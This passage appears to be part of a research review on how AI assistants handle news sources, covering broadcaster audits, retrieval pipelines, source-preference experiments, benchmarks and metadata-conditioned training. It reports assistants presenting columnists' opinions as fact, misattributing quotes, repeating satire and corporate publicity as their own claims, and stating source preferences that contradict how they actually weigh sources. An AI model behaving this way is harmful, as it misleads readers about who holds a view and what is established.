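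The broadcasters included the instruction to see how assistants treat their content. They report that it didn't stop the assistants from using other publishers, and they didn't mark answers down for this. The instruction also can't explain all the errors. Excluding Gemini, 77 of 1,653 answers (about 5%) still had significant editorialization, and an instruction to use Czech Radio gives Copilot no reason to leave out Vondra's name. The instruction therefore casts much more doubt on errors that credit an opinion to the broadcaster than on opinions presented as fact.

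Using public broadcasters' content may also have made the test easier because, according to the EBU, these broadcasters clearly signpost opinions and generally attribute them to specific people. Assistants that choose their own sources may draw on more columns, blogs and campaign material. The broadcasters noted some cases of satirical and partisan sources, but they didn't publish separate ratings for reports, interviews and opinion pieces, so the audits don't show how well assistants handle editorials.

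Neither audit included answers written by people, so the audits don't show how far 24% is from what a newsroom would achieve. A journalist answering "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" in 200 words would sometimes drop an attribution too, and nobody knows how often colleagues would have marked that as an issue. Human summaries were a useful check on Liu and colleagues' test of political leaning because they showed that the test was partly at fault. The EBU replies that news organisations also make such errors but have procedures for acknowledging and correcting them. That is a fair point about accountability, but it doesn't provide a human error rate for comparison.

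It is also unclear how consistently the journalists applied the scale. The BBC ran a small test of agreement in the first audit and called the result "moderate" but did not give the number. The EBU's report includes no measure of agreement. People often disagree about what counts as opinion, as the Dutch readers did when they labelled single sentences for Lin and colleagues.

The EBU describes how it tried to keep the ratings consistent, but gives no measurement of their consistency. The journalists received written and video briefings, with examples of the difference between "some issues" and "significant issues". Each broadcaster's project team then checked that every significant issue was supported by evidence and correctly classified, and the central team checked the data again. These checks would have removed some unjustified complaints, but they did less to find problems that a journalist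 had missed. The EBU doesn't describe a similar check of the lesser issues, so the 176 significant cases deserve more confidence than the 474 lesser ones.

The true number could be higher, because a journalist who rates a whole answer on several qualities can easily miss small attribution errors. Xia and colleagues found errors of this kind by checking browser summaries sentence by sentence.

The organisations that employed the raters also have a stake in the result. Assistants may be taking readers from their websites, and CBC/Radio-Canada is one of the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. In the report's foreword, the BBC and the EBU call for more control over their content and for action by regulators. A journalist may also be especially strict about an answer that attributes to their own employer something it didn't say.

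The broadcasters took their questions from real searches and did not select them to cause mistakes. The BBC suggested in its first report that a regulator or research institute might be better placed to carry out regular audits. The broadcasters also concealed the assistants' names, which should have prevented the raters from favouring one company over another, but the raters still knew that a machine had written every answer. Mixing in some answers by journalists would have solved this problem and provided the missing human comparison.

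Finally, the tested products are out of date. In the 2025 audit, the free version of ChatGPT used GPT-4o, and Gemini used 2.5 Flash. In October 2025, the EBU argued that free products had changed less than paid ones since the test, and Gemini's free version did still use the same model. Newer models have since replaced both. The audits remain a good catalogue of how assistants can mishandle opinions, but their percentages describe the products as they were in mid-2025.

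### Later audits

When the study came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, it was still relying on the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). At an event in Geneva, Luis Jiménez of the EBU complained that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences". Without a byline, readers have one less clue that the text behind an answer is a column.

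One of the 22 broadcasters, NPR in the United States, has since tested a related skill with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They turned false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran into questions. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

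NPR's test used 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had actually shelled it, and every chatbot identified the false premise.

The NPR result is encouraging, but a chatbot can pass that kind of test by checking claims against other reports, which doesn't work for opinions. An assistant could reject every piece of propaganda in the test and still present a columnist's judgement as fact. Newer academic work on news questions has the same limit. For example, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) audits chatbots with factual questions drawn from BBC reporting.

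### How audiences react

The BBC also commissioned a survey from Ipsos on how such errors affect trust. For *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), Ipsos questioned 2,000 people aged 16 to 75 in the United Kingdom in May 2025 and held six workshops with 36 participants in total. Of those surveyed, 81% said that an opinion presented as fact would have a major impact on their trust in an AI summary, almost as many as the 84% who said this of factual errors. The figure was 76% for sourcing errors and 73% for opinions that the AI had added.

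These are respondents' predictions about their own reactions. The survey also included an experiment in which everyone saw a real AI summary with one of the four kinds of error, but only half were told that journalists had found errors in it and what kind they were. Telling people raised the share who instinctively disagreed with the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" by 11 percentage points. The effect is clear but smaller than the 81% might suggest. The figure combines all four kinds of error, so it doesn't show the effect of a misplaced opinion on its own.

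According to Ipsos, an opinion presented as fact is harder for readers to spot than a wrong date, because a calm tone and tidy prose can make a judgement sound true. Only 38% of respondents instinctively said they would question the information in an AI summary. Feedback from the EBU's journalists suggests that checking a single answer could take several hours.

The survey gives some support to the broadcasters' concern about their reputation. About 35% of respondents instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. Workshop participants tended to blame the AI tool for technical slips such as a wrong date, but when a mistake changed the meaning, for example by presenting an opinion as fact, they put more of the blame on the outlet named in the summary. One participant said that such errors might unfairly lead people to distrust the BBC.

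## Do retrieval systems take account of the kind of source they find?

Language models often take account of who published a document, tending to favour a government agency over a social media user, for example. There is much less evidence that they, or the search systems that supply their documents, take account of whether a document is a report, a column or a joke. A common way of preparing web pages for a model removes most of the signs that would show which of these a page is.

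### From the search to the answer

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) describe each step of a retrieval system they built to imitate the usual design. The system answers contested yes-or-no questions, so it shows what could happen to a newspaper editorial when someone asks "Is the tariff formula flawed?"

| Step | What the system does | What represents genre |
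|---|---|---|
| Query | Rewrites the question as statements for and against, such as "The tariff formula is flawed" | Nothing |
| Search | Takes the top 20 Google results for each side | Unknown, because outsiders can't see how Google ranks pages |
| Text extraction | Keeps the raw text and doesn't explicitly include the web address, date or headings | Clues in the wording |
| Passage selection | Keeps the stretch of text that best matches the question | Clues in that stretch |
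| Generation | Gives the model two passages with opposite answers and asks for yes or no | Whatever the model infers from the two passages |

The extraction step removes the most evidence of whether a source is opinion or reporting. It would normally remove both the "Commentary" in the Taylor Swift op-ed's headline and the "opinion" in its web address, for example.

Passage selection removes more. The system moves a window of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) along the page in steps of 256 and keeps the window closest in meaning to the question. An editorial of 1,024 tokens has this many windows:

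(1,024 − 512) / 256 + 1 = 3

Only one of the three includes the opening, and the system discards it if another window matches the question better.

The wording of the query might even favour opinion. Wan and colleagues used statements as search queries to find pages on both sides, but a statement such as "The tariff formula is flawed" is closer to a sentence in an editorial than to one in a reporter's own voice.

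Commercial assistants may pass more information to the model. Their software must have the web addresses, because it displays links. But their search and ranking systems are proprietary, so outsiders can't see what reaches the model.

### Relevance and style

Without the label, a model could still recognise an editorial by its style. Wan and colleagues tested whether style affects which passage a model follows when two passages disagree. They had GPT-4 write contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and collected web pages that support each answer. One version of the collection has 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

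They then measured each passage's win rate, the share of pairings in which the model's answer agrees with that passage. Suppose a passage that supports "yes" is paired with each of five passages that support "no", in both orders. If the model answers "yes" in 7 of those 10 trials, the passage's win rate is 70%.

The models were LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, all long out of date. Their answers depended heavily on how relevant a passage was to the question. Adding an opening line saying the text was about the question substantially raised a passage's win rate. Features that people use to judge credibility, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect on the win rate or slightly lowered it.

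A system that rewards relevance and ignores tone could favour editorials over news reports. An editorial headed "The tariff formula is flawed" directly answers a user's question about the formula, while a report may spread the same dispute over several paragraphs and reach no conclusion. Wan and colleagues did not test whether this happens, since they paired passages by the answer they supported and not by outlet or genre.

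The aspartame example also shows that readers can't always tell whose view an answer repeats. One passage counted as evidence for "no" is a Reuters news report. Much of its case for "no" comes from officials of two trade bodies, the International Sweeteners Association and the International Council of Beverages Associations. A model that answers "no" based on their quotes is repeating the industry's view, but a reader who sees the citation would think the answer came from Reuters.

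### The name of the outlet

Some systems tell the model where a text came from, and the source's name can then influence the model more than the text does. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from six providers. They showed each model two news stories with the same meaning but attributed to different outlets, varied the order, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would choose each outlet about half the time.

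Many models instead favoured some outlets consistently. Larger models, such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4, had stronger preferences than the smallest Llama and Qwen models, and models with strong preferences tended to rank outlets similarly. All 12 models tested are small or medium-sized by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how a leading model of late 2026 would choose.

Khan and colleagues also had models choose between real articles on AllSides, a website that presents left, centre and right coverage of the same story. The models based their choices largely on the outlet, and telling them to disregard the source had little effect.

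Preferring reputable outlets is often sensible, but newspapers publish both reporting and opinion under the same name. A model that trusts a newspaper for its reporting may give too much weight to an op-ed on the same website. Khan and colleagues found that many models recognise an outlet from its web address as well as its name. If the address contains "opinion", a model might use it to identify the genre, or only to identify the source as a respected newspaper.

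One of their results is weak evidence that the names of sections or services could matter. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was given the full name, but only 53% of the time when it was given the service's handle on X, "@apfactcheck". The full name identifies both a news agency and a kind of article, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Models can also adjust their preferences to the subject. When choosing research papers, they selected The New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health and 19% of the time for computer vision. If they adjusted for genre in the same way, they would rank a newspaper lower as a source of fact when the page came from its opinion section. But even the adjustment for subject was weaker for news outlets.

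### The type of source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented sources so that real reputations could not affect the results. They gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of tables. The tables in each pair disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or organisation, such as someone's nationality. Each table could carry the name of a made-up government agency, newspaper, social media user or private person.

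Because a model may favour one answer for other reasons, the researchers compared its probability with and without the source names:

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

Suppose the probability of answer A is 50% when the sources are unnamed. If it rises to 62% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points.

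All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information without one. When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation.

A column's place in this ranking is unclear, because one person writes it but a newspaper publishes it. A model might rank the column higher if its label gives only the newspaper's name than if it gives the columnist's. An editorial would presumably rank as high as the newspaper itself, though it is no more factual than the column.

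Repetition could reverse the ranking. In the next experiment, social media users contradicted a government agency.

| Who contradicted the agency | Average shift | Whose answer the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 points | The users' |
| The same two users, named above one table | 6.2 points | The agency's |
| One user, whose table appeared twice | 30.0 points | The user's |

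The shift is the change in source preference compared with the same contest without the extra user or copy. It was small when two users agreed but their information appeared only once, and large when one user's information appeared twice. The models responded mostly to repeated text and much less to the number of users who provided it.

Repeated text is common in news. Several newspapers may print the same syndicated column, and many more may carry a news agency's report that quotes one economist. A search could return five pages in which that economist calls the tariff formula flawed, and a model that gives weight to repetition could treat one person's judgement as a consensus. Removing duplicates would help with exact copies, but Schuster and colleagues point out that duplicates are harder to remove in realistic systems than in their experiment.

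Telling models to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened its effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training combined with a prompt about credibility worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. In contests between a government agency and an unnamed source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency.

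The experiment leaves out almost everything that distinguishes an editorial from a report. The newspapers appear only as names above tables, the questions have factual answers, and the models had to choose between the answers. A good response about a disputed tariff would often give both views and say who holds each. Schuster and colleagues also tested adding the option "Can't be answered", which was correct given the evidence, but most models gave it a probability below one half.

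A direct test of genre would keep the outlet the same and change the kind of article. For example, it could give a model an editorial and a report from one newspaper that disagree about the tariff formula, and show the opinion label in only half the trials. Neither Wan and colleagues nor Schuster and colleagues make that comparison, and Khan and colleagues' main news experiment keeps the story the same and changes the outlet.

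### What models say about sources and what they do

Asking a model how much it trusts opinion pieces might not reveal how it treats them. Wan and colleagues had models rate how convincing single passages were and found little relation between the ratings and the win rates. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Mini appeared to favour outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when it chose between stories.

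Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated and actual preferences in 195 cases. In 139 of them, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but significantly stronger. In 38, it significantly contradicted the model's behaviour. An assistant may therefore explain that an editorial is weaker evidence than a report and still rely on the editorial when it answers a question about tariffs.

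### Satire used as fact

A system that prefers trusted outlets can still go wrong when one of them publishes comedy. In the 2025 audit by public broadcasters, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini used "Charline Explodes the Facts", a satirical segment on Radio France, as evidence and repeated a lewd joke about Musk's raised arm. It also altered the quotation and linked to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) concluded that assistants need to distinguish suitable from unsuitable content from the same broadcaster.

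The instruction to use Radio France's sources may have led Gemini to the segment, but it doesn't explain why Gemini's answer didn't identify the segment as comedy.

Perplexity made similar mistakes, which the EBU toolkit classifies as type 6.6, an inappropriate category of source. When the Dutch broadcasters NOS and NPO asked the same question about Musk, Perplexity linked to De Speld, a satirical news website, without identifying it as satire. When Radio France asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity drew on a satirical column and stated that arriving in a Tesla at a "left-wing" family dinner can provoke hostility and make the owner feel ashamed. The answer didn't mention that the column was satire or that it was one writer's view.

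Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, repeated satire as advice in May 2024, soon after their US launch. One summary recommended eating at least one small rock a day, which came from an article in The Onion, an American satirical publication. Google explained that few serious pages discuss eating rocks and that a geological software company had republished the article on its own site. Readers who know The Onion can tell from its name that an article is a joke, but they lose that clue when another website republishes the text.

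Satire is in one way easier to handle than opinion, because many of its claims are absurd and a model can check them against information from its training.

### Interested parties and unedited pages

Two other types in the toolkit concern who is responsible for a source. One of them, type 6.7, covers sources with weak editorial control. For example, ChatGPT cited a Reddit discussion to support a claim about why people in East Germany vote for the AfD, a far-right party. Gemini cited a page of AI-written news posts on a site that promotes AI tools and, in another answer, a link to one of its own earlier conversations.

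ARD found that assistants cited its user forums instead of its news articles. This resembles the problem with editorials, because the forum and the articles share a publisher but only the articles are the newsroom's work. A system that stores only "ARD" as the source can't distinguish a listener's comment from a report.

Type 6.8 covers partisan sources that an answer uses without explaining their interest. RTBF asked Gemini how long Vladimir Putin had been president, and Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. RTBF's journalist objected that these sources leave out the constitutional changes that allowed Putin to stay in power. A Kremlin page can be a reasonable source for the official Russian position, as the EBU accepts, but this answer gave readers that position without mentioning those changes.

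Companies and sports bodies promote themselves in the same way. When DW asked what Nvidia is famous for, half of Gemini's sources came from Nvidia, and Gemini described the company's graphics cards as the "leading choice for gamers". When Radio-Canada asked about the 2026 World Cup, Copilot relied entirely on FIFA's pages and predicted a "historic event for global football". Both phrases probably came from the organizations' publicity, although they read as the assistants' own praise.

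Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, complained that assistants treat all sources as equally reliable. They were describing what readers see, so their complaint doesn't contradict the experiments in which models clearly favoured some sources. An assistant may give a newspaper more weight than a blog when it composes an answer, then list both links without telling the reader which is the newspaper and which is the blog.

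These examples of what can go wrong don't establish how often it happens. The broadcasters did not publish a separate rate for satire or partisan sources.

### Which sources assistants cite

Confusing opinion pieces with reports would matter less if assistants rarely cited opinion pieces, but published counts mostly group citations by outlet, not by type of article. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that models cited The Washington Post, The New York Times and CNN most often, and rarely cited the Washington Examiner, the New York Post or Fox News. The researchers had selected ten outlets, but a quarter of ChatGPT's citations, 62.5% of Claude's and nearly all of Gemini's fell outside the list or named no usable source. The Washington Post and The New York Times both publish many opinion pieces, so a count by outlet can't show how many of the citations were to opinion.

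In a 2026 audit, Suzgun and colleagues counted the web domains that six chatbots cited when answering questions based on BBC News articles. English Wikipedia was the most cited domain worldwide, even though five of the six BBC services in the test publish in other languages. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none.

Those differences may result mostly from access rather than judgements of quality. The BBC tells many AI companies' crawlers not to visit its site, and companies that comply will cite it less. Licences and technical blocks therefore help determine which texts a model can read before anyone considers their genre. If the original report is unavailable, the assistant has to rely on other outlets, encyclopaedias or commentary about the event.

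None of these counts gives the share of news citations that lead to opinion pieces. To calculate it, researchers would have to open and classify each cited page. Web addresses could speed up the work on sites that put "opinion" in the path, but many sites don't. Some of the Gemini models' citations are also redirect links, which hide the destination from automated analysis.

### What NewsBench measures

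A benchmark that grades sources could encourage developers to treat editorials differently from reports. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most detailed attempts to grade sources. Forum AI, which built the benchmark, asked experienced journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals how they judge an answer about politics. It then used AI judges to apply these experts' standards across 3,135 prompts.

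The judge labels each source cited in an answer as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial content or informal. It also marks whether a state controls the outlet. A formula turns these labels into a score from 0 to 100.

An editorial and a report from the same newspaper would probably both count as "journalistic". The paper doesn't say which type editorials belong to, and an expert might place some columns elsewhere, but none of the six types is specifically for opinion or satire. If both are "journalistic", an answer based entirely on editorials gets the same source score as one based on reports.

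The categories cover some of the problem sources in the broadcasters' audit. Nvidia's promotional pages would count as "commercial content" and a Reddit discussion as "informal". The Kremlin pages are harder to classify, because the state-control label applies to media organisations and exempts government sites that publish official records.

Experts applied the six types consistently, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 on about 150 test citations. The AI judge, based on GPT-5.2, had a macro-F1 of 0.75 against the experts' final labels. Its F1 was 0.81 when common types counted for more, so it was weaker on some of the rarer types.

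Wilde and colleagues then graded four models as they stood on 10 May 2026, with web search available.

| Model | Average source score | Answers with no false claim | Answers judged neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 58.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.3 | 91.1% | 74.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.7 | 57.1% | 70.1% |

Claude had the best sources, but ChatGPT had the fewest answers with a false claim, so better sources did not guarantee a more accurate answer. Claude's longer answers explain little of this gap in accuracy. Claude made about 17 checkable claims per answer and ChatGPT about 14, but 4.3% of Claude's claims were false, compared with 0.85% of ChatGPT's. These accuracy figures are less certain than the source scores because experts often disagreed about whether a claim was false (alpha = 0.39).

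The source score also excludes answers that cite nothing, so a model could raise its average by omitting links whenever its sources were poor, even though readers would be worse off.

The neutrality score penalises one-sided framing, so it could catch some opinions that an assistant adopts from an editorial. But it concerns partisan positions, so an answer that repeats a columnist's opinion of a new museum would normally pass.

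In a companion paper, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can grade sources without the experts' standards. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to devise their own systems for rating sources. The agents received examples but no expert labels, and each could revise its work once. The table compares their ratings with the experts'. In each row, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

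| Task | Expert-guided judge | Codex's system | Claude Code's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying problematic sources | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Ranking sources by quality | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Ranking whole answers by their sources | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

"Problematic" covered commercial, informal and state-controlled sources, and sources outside their area of expertise. Forum AI has an interest in showing that its expert-guided judges are needed, and the agents had to guess what the experts would count as problematic. Even so, the result resembles one from the CheckThat! contest, where GPT-4o-mini classified sentences much better once the prompt included an explanation of what counted as subjective. A developer who wants an assistant to treat editorials as a separate kind of source will probably have to instruct it to do so and define what counts as an editorial.

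### How much of the blame belongs to retrieval

The audit by Suzgun and colleagues offers the best evidence on the stage at which chatbots go wrong when they answer questions about the news. Over 14 days in February 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC articles published the same day. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause.

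| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found no relevant content, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Gave the answer in an unusable format | 137 | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence it had found | 123 | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, body or place | 67 | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or used old information | 27 | 1.8% |
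| Dropped or misapplied a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

The first two causes, which the researchers attribute to retrieval, account for 71.5% of the errors. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. The chatbots found English pages that gave 10–12% and answered from those.

Some of these retrieval errors involved attribution. When a chatbot couldn't find the article that quoted a particular speaker, it sometimes answered from general knowledge of the subject instead of giving that speaker's claim. Similarly, if asked what Maria Lund, the invented economist, thinks of the tariff formula, an assistant could give a typical economist's view instead of hers.

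The 71.5% figure probably doesn't carry over to opinions presented as fact. Every question had one correct factual answer, and a chatbot that took the right number from an editorial scored the same as one that took it from a news report. The test therefore couldn't detect when a chatbot mistook opinion for reporting unless the mistake changed its answer. Only 90 errors (6%) came from attaching a fact to the wrong entity or from dropping or misapplying a qualifier, the two causes closest to misattribution and lost hedges. However, the questions gave chatbots few chances to make a judgement sound like a fact.

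The broadcasters' examples suggest that poor search plays a smaller part in errors about opinions. Copilot stated Alexandr Vondra's view of NATO as fact, and ChatGPT credited Yulia Svyrydenko's words to President Zelensky. Better search would not have prevented either error, because each assistant had already found a source that identified whose opinion it was.

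## Does training teach a model what kind of source a text came from?

Developers usually train language models on text that isn't labeled with its source, so a model has to infer from the wording whether a passage comes from an editorial or a news report. Researchers have trained small models on text labeled with its source, and these models can adjust their answers to the source someone names. Most experiments identified sources by web address and tested general knowledge, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether models distinguish opinion from reporting.

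### What data preparation removes

Much training text starts as web pages. Software extracts the main text and discards duplicates and low-quality pages. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports that this preparation systematically drops details such as a document's source, author and date. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) notes that a web address often identifies the outlet and country, and that reducing a collection to plain text removes this information.

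A dataset may record where a text came from even if the model never reads that information. FineWeb-Edu, a large open collection of educational web pages, stores each page's address alongside its text, but in ordinary training the model receives only the text. The model would therefore read an editorial at courier.example/opinion/tariff-formula without seeing its address.

A label such as "Opinion" sometimes remains in the training data because text extraction doesn't always remove it. But training software also joins documents and cuts the result into sequences of equal length, often a few thousand tokens, so a sequence can begin in the middle of an article, after the label and byline. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) made every sequence start with a new document and found that this improved their models' performance.

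When a text has no label, a model can still use its wording, which is enough for trained classifiers to identify most opinion pieces. Training a model to predict the next word encourages it to learn these clues because, for example, an angry opening makes further criticism more likely.

Models also learn about outlets from texts that mention them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text have learned to treat some news outlets as more credible than others. It finds that these preferences correlate with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources. The experiment covers only eight outlets, and an outlet's reputation doesn't show whether a particular article is a report or a column.

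### Predicting text with and without its source

In ordinary training, a model assigns a probability to each token based on the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

ordinary loss = −Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

Metadata conditioning puts information about the source in front of the document, so the model can use it in every prediction:

conditioned loss = −Σ log P(token | source, earlier tokens)

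The sum usually covers only the document's own tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the source information itself.

Suppose 1,000 articles contain a sentence that starts "Since the tariff took effect, food prices have" and ends with either "risen" or "held steady". The ending is "risen" in most of the opinion pieces and "held steady" in most of the news reports.

| Kind of article | "risen" | "held steady" | Total |
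|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion pieces | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| News reports | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| All | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

An ordinary model would learn to complete the sentence with "risen" about 66% of the time, which reflects how often the claim appears, not how good the evidence for it is. A model trained with genre labels would learn to write "risen" 90% of the time after the label "opinion" and 10% after "news report".

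If a user gives no label, the second model has to allow for both kinds of source:

P(risen) = P(opinion) × 0.9 + P(report) × 0.1 = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The ordinary model gives the same answer. Labels in training therefore make little difference to a user who asks a plain question, unless the developer also supplies a label when the model answers.

The wording of a question can shift the result. Suppose a user writes in a style four times as common in opinion pieces as in reports. The probability of "opinion" then increases from 70% to 90%, and that of "risen" increases to 82%. An ordinary model could make the same adjustment, since it has also learned which styles and content go together. Either model is therefore more likely to give the columnists' answer to an angry question.

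The labels also don't show which sources are right. The model learns what news reports tend to say, so if the reports are wrong about food prices, the label "news report" will lead it to the wrong answer.

A label must also differ between the two kinds of article. If all 1,000 articles came from the Courier and the label gave only the domain, courier.example, every label would be the same and the probability would stay at 66%. The full address could separate the two kinds only if the newspaper puts a word such as "opinion" in it.

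### Web addresses as source labels

CTRL, a language model from 2019, is an early example of the method. Gao and colleagues explain that its developers put "control codes", such as source domains, before the training documents. A user could then steer the model's writing by choosing a code. A domain can distinguish a newspaper from a forum, but not the newspaper's editorials from its reports.

Gao and colleagues applied the idea to more modern models with a method they call MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document follows its domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. For the last 10%, the model trains on documents alone, so that it learns to work without the domain name. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training on the same amount of text. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to match MeCo.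 Without the final stage, MeCo's score fell to 50.3%, which suggests that a model can come to depend on source information.

Users can also supply a web address when they ask a question. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model and questions were the same each time, so the address caused the differences. An "opinion" or "news" label might have a similar effect, but Gao and colleagues didn't test one.

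The addresses don't have to mean anything to help training. When the researchers replaced each domain with a random string, the average score was still 56.7%. They conclude that the benefit comes from grouping documents together. A developer could therefore mark opinion pieces with an arbitrary but consistent code. Full addresses, which can include section names, scored 56.8%, practically the same as domains. But the tests didn't cover anything on which a newspaper's columns and reports would disagree, so this result doesn't show that section names are useless.

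In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues used full addresses from the start. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when five worked examples preceded each test question. Without examples, it scored 46.9% and the ordinary model scored 46.7%. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the improvement from MeCo, possibly because they used different data, models and evaluation software.

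The same experiments included labels for each page's topic and format, which another program had assigned. A format label is closer to genre than the page's address is. These labels didn't speed up training, but they helped steer the finished model. When the researchers supplied suitable labels with the test questions, the average score rose from 46.7% to 47.5%.

Fan and colleagues could also exaggerate a label's effect. Before a model chooses a word, it gives each candidate a score, and they adjusted that score as follows:

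guided score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

With γ = 1, this is the ordinary effect of the label, but they mostly used γ = 1.5. In the tariff example, the label "news report" lowers the probability of "risen" from 66% to 10%, and γ = 1.5 would lower it to about 3%. The model would then assert the rise less often than the reports do, so this kind of steering can misrepresent the source it is meant to imitate.

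*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested separate parts of the address. The table shows the same parts for the address of the Courier's editorial, with the average scores on nine tests.

| Text placed before the document | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7% |
| Prefix | https:// | 46.6% |
| Domain | courier.example | 47.2% |
| Rest of the address | /opinion/tariff-formula | 46.9% |
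| Full address | https://courier.example/opinion/tariff-formula | 47.7% |

The full address did best, which suggests that the part after the domain helps. But that part often summarises the page's subject, so the gain may have nothing to do with section names.

The researchers also trained small classifiers to identify, from the models' internal activity, which of 13 writers had written an article in the British newspaper The Guardian. This worked best on models trained with full addresses or detailed topic and format labels. Source information may therefore help a model represent writing style, which is one clue to genre. The researchers didn't check whether the models also represented the difference between reports and opinion pieces.

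They found that, of the labels placed before the text, only detailed ones sped up training. A label with two values, "report" and "opinion", would be slightly coarser than their three-level quality score, which didn't speed up training. Such a label might still help a model keep opinions separate from reported facts without raising its general test scores, and a developer who looked only at those scores would see no reason to add it.

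### When source information helps and when it hurts

Training with source labels can make a model worse at inferring the source of unlabelled text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* Each sequence followed one of 32 grammars, defined by five two-way choices. For some models, half the training sequences carried labels for some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether it could finish the sequence grammatically.

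| Labels seen in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three of the five choices | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five choices | 0% | 74% | 83% |

With short prompts, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. They had been able to rely on the labels during training and were worse at working out the grammar from a few symbols. With longer prompts, they caught up, and the model with three labels did best.

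A question such as "Did the tariff raise food prices?" is also short and has few signs of genre. If the result holds for ordinary language, a model trained with genre labels could handle such questions worse when they come without a label. However, artificial grammars are much simpler than news. Higuchi and colleagues also mixed labelled and unlabelled sequences throughout training, whereas MeCo ends training with unlabelled text.

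In the experiment closest to the tariff example, which concerns geography, Mukherjee and colleagues trained models from scratch on online news articles, with and without each article's full web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures, and changed only the country and continent in the prompt. They counted how often the model's preference moved towards the right answer for each country.

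The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, switched correctly in 24.1% of cases if it had seen source information in training and 21.4% if it hadn't. Both versions received the same information with the question. At 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. Training with source information therefore helped a little, but models trained without it still switched correctly more than three-quarters as often. By analogy, labelling a passage as an editorial when asking the question might matter more than labelling editorials during training.

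Mukherjee and colleagues propose using the same test for other kinds of source information, such as whether a text comes from a book or the web, but they didn't run those tests. For news, researchers could ask a model whether food prices have risen, putting "opinion" in half the prompts and "news report" in the other half.

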